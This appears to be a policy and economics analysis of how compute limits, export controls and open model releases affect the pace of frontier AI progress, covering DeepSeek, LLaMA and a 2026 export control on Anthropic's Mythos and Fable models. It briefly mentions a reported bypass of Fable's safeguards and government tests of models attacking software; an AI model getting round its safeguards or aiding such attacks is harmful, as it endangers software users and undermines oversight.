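The table converts several changes in compute into days of frontier progress. The losses of 1.7% and 8.3% come from the earlier examples of licences that take chips from existing buyers.

| Change in a frontier developer's compute | Proportional model | Value used by Cunningham and colleagues | Value found by Ho and colleagues |
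|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% less | 4 days lost | 3 days lost | 2 days lost |
| 8.3% less | 20 days lost | 15 days lost | 10 days lost |
| 10% more | 22 days gained | 16 days gained | 11 days gained |
| Twice as much | 157 days gained | 117 days gained | 77 days gained |

The estimates in the three columns differ by a factor of two, much less than the uncertainty about how many chips a licence would take from frontier developers. For small diversions, all three are days or weeks.

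A one-time loss of chips also matters less over time. If a developer loses 10% of its compute but then buys as many chips as it had planned, the missing chips are 2% of its planned total a year later, when that total has grown fivefold. The delay shrinks from about 24 days to less than 5. It would shrink more slowly if losing the chips also reduced the developer's revenue.

Extra compute is worth more time when compute grows more slowly. If compute grew only 3.3-fold a year, 10% more would equal 29 days of growth, and if it doubled each year, 10% more would equal 50 days. The same diversion of chips would therefore delay the frontier more when chipmakers can't expand quickly.

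How soon a loss of compute affects a developer's models depends on which work the developer cuts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A developer could keep its next model on schedule by cancelling experiments, but the effect would then appear in later models.

A shortage can delay the frontier less than it delays the leading developer. If the leader is delayed by three weeks and an unaffected rival is one week behind, the frontier is delayed by only one week. If the shortage affects every leading developer, there is no unaffected rival to limit the delay.

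### Did compute growth speed up after 2024?

Researchers can test the proportional model against later events. Time horizons doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about four months since 2024. If the model is right, the exponential growth rate of compute should have risen by a factor of 7/4. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so it should now be growing about fourteenfold a year (4.5 to the power 1.75), or about ninefold using Kwa and colleagues' more conservative estimate of 143 days for models from 2024.

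Compute growth probably did not speed up that much. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The 84% rise in capital spending that Fitzgerald reports for the third quarter of 2026 would buy nine to fourteen times as much compute only if each dollar bought five to eight times as much as a year earlier. However, the model concerns the compute that leading developers use for research and training, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that there is little data on training compute since 2024. A developer can increase its own compute faster than the total stock grows for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. To turn 3.3-fold growth into fourteenfold growth, its share would have to more than quadruple every year. A developer that started with 5% of all chips would have nearly 90% after two years.

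Chance alone is unlikely to explain the acceleration, because the faster pace on the ECI has now held for two years. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of capability improvement rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, but their procedure also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate to explain the faster progress. Ho and another researcher estimate that reasoning gives a gain equivalent to ten times as much pre-training compute. With γ at 0.45, a tenfold gain lengthens the horizon by about 1.5 doublings. Moving from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time requires about 1.3 extra doublings every year, so a single tenfold gain would account for roughly fourteen months of faster progress. The faster pace has lasted longer than that. Further gains from training models to reason, more compute spent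 on each answer, or AI systems that help with research could explain the rest.

Either way, one of the model's two steady trends no longer holds. If the horizon started growing faster and compute didn't, γ or the rate of algorithmic progress must have risen for some other reason, which makes the forecast that halving compute growth halves progress less reliable. And if the frontier now moves 1.75 times as fast with the same growth in compute, 10% more compute moves it ahead by about twelve days instead of three weeks.

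Compute still matters, because reasoning models need a great deal of it, both in training and each time they answer a question. But the model of AI progress counts only training and experimental compute, so it can't be used to estimate how much a developer would lose from having fewer chips for producing long answers.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The proportional model also assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor whether a developer has a little or a lot. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this and found that, for the most important improvements, the factor depends on how much compute the developer has.

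Researchers trained small language models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each weakened version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the older LSTM neural network reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. An earlier estimate for all algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of 22,000.

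Scale explains much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level, which takes more compute. Extrapolating these results to 2023 compute budgets gives a reduction of about 350-fold. A later rule for balancing model size against training data adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes make up 88%, measured in logarithms, of the 3,360-fold total reduction that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. A developer still using 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only about 20-fold from the same decade of research.

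The 350-fold figure comes from a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and 2023 compute budgets are about a million times larger than the 10¹⁶ operations at which the fitted curves begin. A small error in the slope of either curve would change the figure a lot, though Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gain when they vary the difference in slopes by 25%. Their study stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

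If they are right, studies that attribute efficiency gains to the passage of time credit algorithms with some gains that came from compute. Without the growth in compute, the Transformer would have been a much smaller improvement. Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute matters most at the frontier, but the two studies aren't fully independent because Neil Thompson of MIT worked on both.

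Adding this effect to the three weeks for 10% more compute would count it twice. Frontier developers and the Llama and Qwen families already use Transformers, so the measured γ includes whatever Transformers gain from scale. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about baselines. A series of ever larger modern models seems to gain 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when measured against an LSTM, but gains nothing when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

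A developer short of chips may discard an idea that works well only at large scale, because it looks unimpressive in a small experiment. Having 10% fewer chips for experiments could therefore reduce future discoveries by more than 10%, since the largest experiments are the most likely to be cut. The loss would be greatest if the chips were taken from a frontier developer, and a follower that gained them might still have too few to run the same experiments.

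## Can better algorithms make up for missing chips?

A developer with half as many chips can train an equally good model if its algorithms need half as much compute. But finding such algorithms takes experiments, which also need chips. A restricted developer's ability to make up for a shortage therefore depends on how well its researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments. It also depends on who else gets the algorithms, because a rival with more chips gains just as much from them.

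### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to estimate it for AI research. Let K be the compute used for research and L the number of researchers. Together they produce research effort F:

F = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

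The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters. F replaces experimental compute in the earlier equation for algorithmic progress, so more effort makes algorithms improve faster. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

The table shows what three values of σ imply for a developer that starts with one unit of each input and a weight of 0.5.

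| σ | Effort after losing 8.3% of compute | Effort after losing 90% of compute | Researchers needed to offset the 90% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 96% | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 96% | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.1 | 95% | 11% | no number is enough |

σ hardly matters for a frontier developer that loses a few per cent of its chips to a licensed buyer. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer has chosen the cheapest mix of inputs, losing 1% of one input lowers research effort by roughly 1% times that input's share of research spending, whatever σ is. But for a Chinese developer cut off from most of the chips it wanted, the controls could slow research by half or almost stop it, depending on σ.

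### Estimating it from prices

Nobody observes research effort directly, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what developers buy. They assume that a developer gets any given amount of effort as cheaply as it can. If w is the wage and r is the price of compute, it minimises wL + rK with F held fixed. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on compute, which gives

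w/r = ((1 − a)/a)·(K/L)^(1/σ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln(a/(1 − a)).

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a regression. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and developers respond by using 2.58% more compute per researcher, σ is 2.58.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind. Headcounts come from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Some of the wages come from company accounts, and the rest come from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used.

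The regression gives σ = 2.58, so researchers could replace compute quite easily. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the current frontier model, which grows every year. They replaced K in the formula with the number of frontier-sized experiments a developer can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. With training compute added to the regression, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

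The same facts can make compute and researchers look like substitutes (σ above 1) or complements (σ below 1), depending on how compute is measured. Suppose that over several years wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises sixfold, and the frontier training run grows tenfold. If we measure raw compute, σ is ln 6/ln 2, or 2.58. If we measure frontier-sized experiments instead, each one needs ten times as much compute at half the relative price, so its cost relative to a researcher's wage rises fivefold. Experiments per researcher fall only to 0.6 of their old level, so σ is ln 0.6/ln 0.2, or 0.32.

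### Why the one-third assumption matters

Both versions use estimates of research compute rather than measurements. The Information, a news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Using a different constant ratio would not change either estimate, but both could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

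With the ratio fixed, the number of frontier-sized experiments is constant in the data, so all the variation in experiments per researcher comes from headcount. The second version therefore mostly measures how hiring moved with wages and chip prices, and Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that it could be badly wrong for that reason. It explains 98% of the variation, but partly because training compute is on both sides of the regression.

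If the ratio of research to training compute in the invented example had fallen to a third of its starting value, compute per researcher would have doubled instead of rising sixfold, and both versions would give a σ of exactly 1. If the ratio had tripled, they would give 4.2 and −0.4, even further apart. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That implies a ratio of nine to one, 27 times the value that Whitfill and Wu used. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research compute, which adds to the doubt.

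The first version is also sensitive to other choices. Its estimate falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The latter is below 1, which would make the two inputs complements. The second version's estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but every check keeps the research ratio constant over time.

An older study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), avoids this problem by looking at research results. It relates the performance of 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021 to the compute and skill of the teams that built them. Its estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1, but they rely on an approximation that is most accurate when σ is close to 1, so they are weaker evidence against extreme values than the clustering suggests. The models were also tiny by today's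 standards.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each team gets, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Even a good estimate for 2014 to 2024 might not apply now, because it assumes that people do the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI systems do much of the work, adding labour also requires chips, so a developer short of chips can't make up for the shortage by adding labour.

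### How much compute past innovations needed

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training, that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then asked how many of the 36 would still have been possible under a cap on compute.

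About half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap of eight H100 chips, and about half under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The Transformer needed only eight chips from 2016. Nine innovations took almost no compute, because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result and can be checked without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. The original test of one method for splitting a model across machines ran on hardware equal to almost 480 H100s.

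But requirements are rising. Excluding the nine, the operations used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Barnett's list, sorted by date, shows how quickly a fixed cap would have started to bind. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations.

| Date of innovation | Number in the list | Number within 2 × 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 13 | 8 |
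| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The "about half" figure therefore combines nearly all of the early innovations with none of the latest ones. Part of the trend may come from how Barnett built the list. Five of the eight innovations from 2024 are DeepSeek's own, and developers tend to cite their own work and test it on large models. The papers behind these eight innovations don't report how much hardware was used, so the eight-chip result doesn't cover 2024.

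Counting innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. The two changes that matter most in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates are the Transformer and the rule for balancing model size against data. The Transformer fits easily under both caps. Finding the rule took about 10²³ operations, some 50 times GPT-2's training compute, because it required training models of many sizes.

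### From compute caps to export controls

Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware. His figures are better evidence for this than the caps are. DeepSeek's five innovations took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations in total. DeepSeek is thought to have 10,000 H800s, which could do that in about a day and a half at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

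Barnett acknowledges that his figures omit failed experiments and early exploration, which could have used much more compute than the published experiments. But even if the true total were twenty times as high, DeepSeek's five innovations would have occupied those chips for only about a month. He projects that the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, which a restricted country could also supply.

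A more serious objection is that Barnett's figures leave out the compute that other developers later used to test many of the methods on large models. The original papers for those methods contain no large-scale test, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. A developer without enough compute for large tests would have to wait for someone else to run them or risk a whole training run on an unproven method.

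The list also leaves out closed laboratories, which run the largest experiments and don't publish their best methods, and training models to reason, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. Barnett's inference therefore applies to progress that appears in papers and provides little evidence about what sets the pace at the frontier.

In other respects, the caps exaggerate the effect of an export control. Researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The caps also apply to every researcher, whereas an export control leaves researchers in other countries free to use as many chips as they can buy. Thirty of the 36 innovations came from outside China, and Chinese developers could read about them in published papers.

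### DeepSeek under the controls

DeepSeek is the usual example of good algorithms overcoming a chip shortage. In its report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and noted that this excluded earlier experiments. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times as much. The low cost of the final run shows that the method is efficient, but a developer with few chips might not have been able to find it.

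Many of V3's methods get around the slow links between H800s, which is good evidence that the restriction influenced DeepSeek's engineering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the next generation, describes further efficiency methods, including exchanging data between chips while they calculate, compressing the model's record of long texts, and training with four-bit numbers. V4 also uses a design that DeepSeek had tested on models of 3 to 27 billion parameters, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Touts New Training Method as China Pushes AI Efficiency* (2026). In that case, at least, fairly small experiments led to a method that DeepSeek used in its flagship model.

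DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2026 that China was 6 to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent, according to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026). TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports that he also said DeepSeek's compute limits the size of model it can train. He does not claim that algorithms have made up for the missing chips, but he was speaking to investors, so he had a reason to blame something that money could fix.

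His plans fit what he said, though. He intends to buy as many Nvidia chips as he can at a reasonable price, and he has made training on Huawei chips one of the company's biggest bets. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* reports that DeepSeek is training a model with 2 trillion parameters. It cites a Chinese media estimate that this takes the equivalent of 30,000 H100s, or about 60,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Lianhe Zaobao's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？* cites industry sources who say that moving from Nvidia to Huawei could add at least 50% to a developer's time and costs. In November DeepSeek reduced the maximum length of users' input and blamed a lack of computing power.

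DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 12.5 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of 6.5 points per unit of log compute. At that rate, a developer with equally good algorithms would be 12.5 points behind if it had about one-seventh of the leader's compute. If DeepSeek had less compute than that, better algorithms or training on American models' outputs made up for part of the shortage.

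By late October, the best Chinese model on another index, from Artificial Analysis, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46 points, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 32, but it is one of the company's smaller models. Moonshot was about level with DeepSeek in April, but in July its Kimi K3, reportedly trained on rented chips abroad, scored eight points more than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. We would expect this if a lack of chips were holding DeepSeek back, but K3 was also three months newer, and a comparison of two companies can't settle the question.

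### Did scarcity cause the new methods?

To tell whether the controls made DeepSeek more efficient, we would need to know what it would have invented if it could have bought H100s. Press reports often treat its efficiency as a result of the controls. Bloomberg, for instance, wrote that the restrictions had forced Chinese researchers into unconventional methods. The controls did come first, in 2022 and 2023, and the methods followed in 2024, but DeepSeek might have developed the same methods without the controls.

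Across the industry, the compute needed to reach a given capability had been falling by a factor of about three each year, and Gregory Allen argues in a CSIS report that DeepSeek's gains continued that trend. American developers looked for savings even though they had plenty of chips, because a developer that halves its training costs can spend the difference on a better model. DeepSeek's parent company had also worked on efficient computing for its trading business since before the controls.

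Barnett found 17 innovations in V3, of which DeepSeek developed only 5. Eleven of the other 12 came from outside China, including an American method for training with eight-bit numbers. A chip shortage in China didn't cause those 11, but it may have made DeepSeek quicker to adopt them, which would be a real but smaller effect.

DeepSeek's success also can't show that scarcity reliably produces better algorithms, because of selection bias. The controls applied to every Chinese developer, and DeepSeek is famous because it did unusually well. If scarcity reliably had this effect, most restricted developers should have improved faster than similar developers with enough chips.

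A better test would compare periods when the rules restricted different things. The H800 had slow links between chips, while the H20, which replaced it, mainly lacked processing power. If restrictions steer research, Chinese papers should have shifted from reducing communication between chips to reducing computation after October 2023, and American papers should have shifted less. Restrictions probably do steer research to some extent, since DeepSeek worked on ways to cope with slow links. But a restriction can change which problems researchers work on without increasing how many they solve, and working around slow links leaves less time for ideas that would help on any chip.

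Even if a chip shortage did lead to a valuable discovery, the restricted developer might not be the only one to benefit. DeepSeek describes most of its methods in detail, and Allen reports that American companies were already applying them in early 2025. Those companies have far more chips, so the discovery could speed up frontier AI without narrowing the gap between them and the restricted developer.

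## Do open model releases help others advance the frontier?

American developers with better models than DeepSeek's could use its published methods but had little use for its weights. An open release can therefore speed up frontier AI even when the released model is well behind the frontier, if other developers can use the methods published with it.

### Four routes from a release to progress

| Route | Who gains first | How it could move the frontier |
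|---|---|---|
| Reusing the weights | Developers with worse models | Someone improves the model enough to overtake the leader |
| Copying published techniques | Anyone who didn't know them, including the leader | The leader gets more out of its chips |
| Training on the model's outputs | Developers with worse models | A follower catches up and then overtakes |
| Wider participation in research | Academics and small companies | Their findings reach the leader |

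Reusing open weights mostly helps developers who are behind the frontier. Epoch AI put the best open models of early 2026 eight points behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. If a developer downloads such a model and works on it for three months, the frontier rises by 3.5 points in that time, so the developer has to add 11.5 points to catch up. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 4.5 points per doubling of compute, we would expect a gain of that size from about six times as much compute. A developer with that many chips could probably train its own model from scratch.

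Narrow tasks are an exception. Habibi (2025) notes in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that GPT-4 was far ahead of Meta's open LLaMA models in mathematics and coding. Yet other developers reported that two models they built from LLaMA, one tested on mathematics and the other on coding, scored close to GPT-4 or slightly above it.

Published techniques are the most direct way to help the leader advance the frontier, because a developer that is behind overall can still have a method the leader lacks. If a method made the leader's compute go 10% further, its models would arrive about 11 to 22 days sooner, based on the estimates for 10% more chips. The gain lasts only until the leader would have found the method itself. Developers can share techniques without releasing weights, as Google did when it described the Transformer in a paper that anyone could use. They can also publish weights while revealing little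 about how they trained them.

A follower can train on a closed model's outputs by paying for access and saving its answers. Open weights make this kind of training easier because no company can cut off the follower's access. But a leader has little to learn from a weaker model's answers, so the benefit goes mainly to followers.

Open model releases let more researchers take part, which could help advance the frontier, but slowly. Outside researchers must first find something useful using an open model, and the leading developer must then learn of it and check that it works on a much larger model.

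### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI's estimate of about four months covers only published models, so open models are probably further behind what the leaders can use internally.

Developers' release decisions help explain the lag. Habibi compared 86 models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge scored out of 100. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model openly for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model of its time. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that developers tend to hold back the models whose weights would be most useful at the frontier.

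A single figure for the lag also doesn't show large differences between skills. Overall, Kimi K3 was about five points behind the frontier at its release. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of K3's ability to attack software. In 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

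Whether open models seem to be catching up depends partly on the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader with a follower whose effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms and hardware) grows more slowly. Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C. Both start at C₀, and each year the follower's compute grows by a factor a and the leader's by a larger factor b. After t years the gap is

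P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

If P has a maximum, as a percentage score does, the gap eventually shrinks toward zero because both developers approach the same limit. If P is the logarithm of compute, the gap is t·log(b/a), which grows forever.

If the leader's error rate on a test falls from 10% to 1% and the follower's falls from 20% to 2%, the gap between their scores shrinks from ten points to one, although the follower still makes twice as many mistakes. A narrowing gap on a test with a fixed maximum score is therefore weak evidence that open releases have helped followers catch up. Epoch AI's index and the time horizon are better suited to this question because they have no fixed maximum.

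### What happened after Meta released LLaMA?

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later the weights leaked, and anyone could download them. Habibi used the announcement as the start date of an event study of whether researchers became more active. LLaMA could have raised the growth rate if it led people to do more research, whereas only replacing older open models would have produced a one-time improvement.

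The treated group was about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on large language models, excluding Meta's employees. The comparison group was about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular software projects unrelated to AI. Over 21 weeks, Habibi counted each person's weekly contributions on GitHub, which include code changes and reviews of other people's changes. The outcome was the percentage difference from that person's average before the release.

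The language-model researchers became less active in the first week, which Habibi attributes to their trying out the new model instead of working on existing projects. Their activity then rose for several weeks and levelled off. The main estimate, which excludes the first week, is a 120% increase relative to the comparison group, with 135% for academics and 89% for industry researchers. Estimates range from 40% to 140% across methods and time periods.

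Habibi warns against strong causal claims, because language-model research was already very active and the data don't show who used LLaMA. The treated group's activity was also rising moderately before the release, but adjusting for that trend hardly changed the results. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, so Habibi also ran a version that stopped the day before, and the increase was smaller but still significant. However, even this shorter period includes 1 March, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to programmers through a paid interface. That gave language-model researchers another reason to write code and was less relevant to most of the comparison group.

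The way the treated group was chosen could also produce a rise in activity by itself. Habibi found the researchers through a database of papers that was downloaded in January 2024. If the database includes papers from after LLaMA's release, some people are in the treated group because they wrote language-model code that spring, and their activity would have risen then even if Meta had not released LLaMA.

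The percentages also exaggerate how much extra work people did. If one researcher goes from 0.2 contributions a week to 1, and another from 20 to 21, the average percentage increase is just over 200%, but the total rises by only 9%. Habibi's estimate from raw counts is 0.78 extra contributions per person per week. A related estimate of 1.13 appears to be a ratio, which would mean 13% more contributions. Thirteen per cent is probably closer to the change in total activity than 120%, though that estimate has the same causal problems.

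The increase in changes to public code was clear only among academics. This is some evidence that releases widen participation, but LLaMA's effect on the frontier would depend on whether leading developers used what those academics found.

### Can outsiders improve an open model?

Jin and colleagues studied the reuse of weights by comparing the scores of 189 official American and Chinese models with those of 1,792 versions that other people had modified, mostly by training them further on specific kinds of task. The scores come from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and cover April 2023 to March 2025. The leaderboard has six tests, including graduate-level science questions and hard mathematics.

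In every size class, the best modified models repeatedly matched or beat the best official ones. The advantage was largest for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and narrowed with size, so modification added least to the models closest to the frontier. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because large official releases are already closer to the best achievable performance.

Part of the advantage may be luck, because there are more than nine modified models for each official one. One comparison set 207 modified versions against a single official Qwen model. If all of them were as good as the original, and each score had a random error of about one point, the highest scorer would still appear nearly three points better. Developers can also tune a small model to a familiar set of tests. The leaderboard doesn't include closed models, so the comparison can't establish whether any modified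 model passed the frontier.

Open models, including Chinese ones, reach researchers at American companies. Jin and colleagues found that company researchers in the United States and China mention each other's open models in their papers, with a modest preference for models from their own country. This makes it more plausible that findings from open models spread to leading developers, but a paper may mention a model only to compare scores.

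### Do open contests produce faster progress?

Programming contests allow a more direct comparison of open and closed research. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied 19 contests with problems so hard that participants could only look for better approximate solutions. In the early contests, participants could see each other's solutions immediately. In later ones, the organisers hid all solutions for the first two days. Over equal lengths of time, the open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as the closed phases.

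Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which each attempt is either a completely new solution or a small change to the best existing one. Participants who can't see the best solution have to improve their own weaker solutions or try something completely new. Most new records in the model come from small changes, so hiding solutions slows progress.

The switch in rules wasn't random, and later contests may have attracted different people. Yin and Wang also compared the two phases within the same contests, which removes that problem. But when the organisers revealed the solutions after two days, participants could combine two days' worth of private ideas at once, and this alone could have caused a burst of records. Tiny improvements and breakthroughs also each count as one record, so 2.3 times as many records need not mean 2.3 times as much progress.

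In contests, as in frontier AI, much of the improvement comes from refining existing work. But a contestant can test a small change in minutes at almost no cost. A frontier developer needs thousands of chips for a full training run, so letting ten times as many people see a model doesn't lead to ten times as many attempts at the frontier. Yin and Wang's estimate would apply better to small experiments on open models, which are cheap enough for many people to run.

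The contests also reveal the best solution anyone has found. Open models are usually months behind the leading developer's best model, so the equivalent would be for that developer to publish its best weights and training methods. Yin and Wang predict that open AI development would produce faster progress, but their experiment on openness covers only contests.

Another of their findings may describe closed AI development better. In contests with hidden solutions, only the record holder could see the best solution and build on it. In the model, the record holder's chance of setting a new record after n attempts is proportional to 1/ln n, and everyone else's is proportional to 1/n. Between the 100th and the 1,000th attempt, the record holder's chance drops by a third and everyone else's by 90%. The contest data roughly follow this pattern. Publishing a solution well below the record would do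 little to remove the leader's advantage.

### Evidence from mice, genes and patents

Economists have studied how gaining or losing access to an important input affects research in fields other than AI. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with the chemical company DuPont that made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compares papers based on these mice with papers based on other engineered mice. Research building on the affected mice increased significantly after the agreements, mainly because scientists took it in new directions.

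*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2013) studied human genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera restricted the use of its data for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced the same genes. The restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%. Free access would therefore have raised this work by 25 to 43%.

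By contrast, Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) compared successful and unsuccessful gene patent applications in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* and found that patents had no important effect on later research. One possible reason for the difference is that a patent application makes the gene sequence public, while Celera controlled access to its data. If so, a restrictive licence on published weights may hinder later research much less than keeping the weights secret.

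During the First World War, the US government seized German-owned patents and later licensed them to American companies. *Compulsory Licensing* (Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena, 2012) analysed nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and found that American inventors patented about 20% more in the affected fields, though the effect took several years to appear. This finding is good evidence that access helps followers, since German chemistry was ahead at the time.

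Another case suggests that access to a technology might not be enough when other barriers remain. In 1956 a legal settlement forced the telephone company Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications but none within it, where Bell still shut out competitors. Open weights might similarly lead to many new uses of AI but make little difference to frontier training, which requires a large supply of chips.

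The estimates of 20 to 43% are a better guide than the contest result to how much access could increase research, but they count papers, patents and products rather than frontier progress. Suppose research using open models supplies a tenth of the ideas behind frontier progress, and access to those models increases this research by 30%. If progress is proportional to the number of ideas, the frontier would move about 3% faster, which is about 11 extra days of progress a year. Nobody seems to have measured the actual share, which could easily be much smaller or larger than a tenth. A single release would probably matter less than open models as a whole, because an open model often has close substitutes, unlike a gene whose sequence only one company holds.

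### What happened when the US government withdrew access?

If access to advanced models speeds up research, taking it away should slow research down. Anthropic released two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, according to a notice reproduced in a blog post by Willison (2026). Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Three days after the release, the US government required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first American export control on an AI model.

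Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Woodward and Rogoyski say it did so because separating users by nationality at short notice was difficult. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

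Gold (2026) writes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that the government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The government may also have had a reason more directly related to how knowledge spreads. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials feared a Chinese-linked group could train a model on Mythos's outputs.

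In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) expected the order to increase the use of open models. Figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models, are consistent with this. Anthropic's share of traffic was 19.1% in the week before the release, 20.7% in the week of the release and 17.6% in the last week of June. Zhipu's open GLM models rose from nothing to 6.7% in the second half of June. But Zhipu released a new GLM model in the week after the order, which could explain the rise even if the order had no effect.

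No published study appears to have measured how losing access to Mythos and Fable affected AI research, and any effect would be very hard to detect. Customers had the models for only three days before losing access for 19, and they could still use Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models. Even if Mythos and Fable had made everyone's research 10% faster, losing them for 19 days would have delayed progress by only about two days.

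Anthropic could make a better comparison. If its American employees kept access to the models between 12 and 26 June, the order divided people in the same company by nationality, for reasons unrelated to how quickly their projects were advancing. Anthropic could compare how much each group's output changed, although employees with access could have run the models for colleagues without it, and two weeks is a short time. This would estimate how much a closed model helps frontier researchers, but it would provide little evidence about open releases, because people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after the developer or a government withdraws permission.

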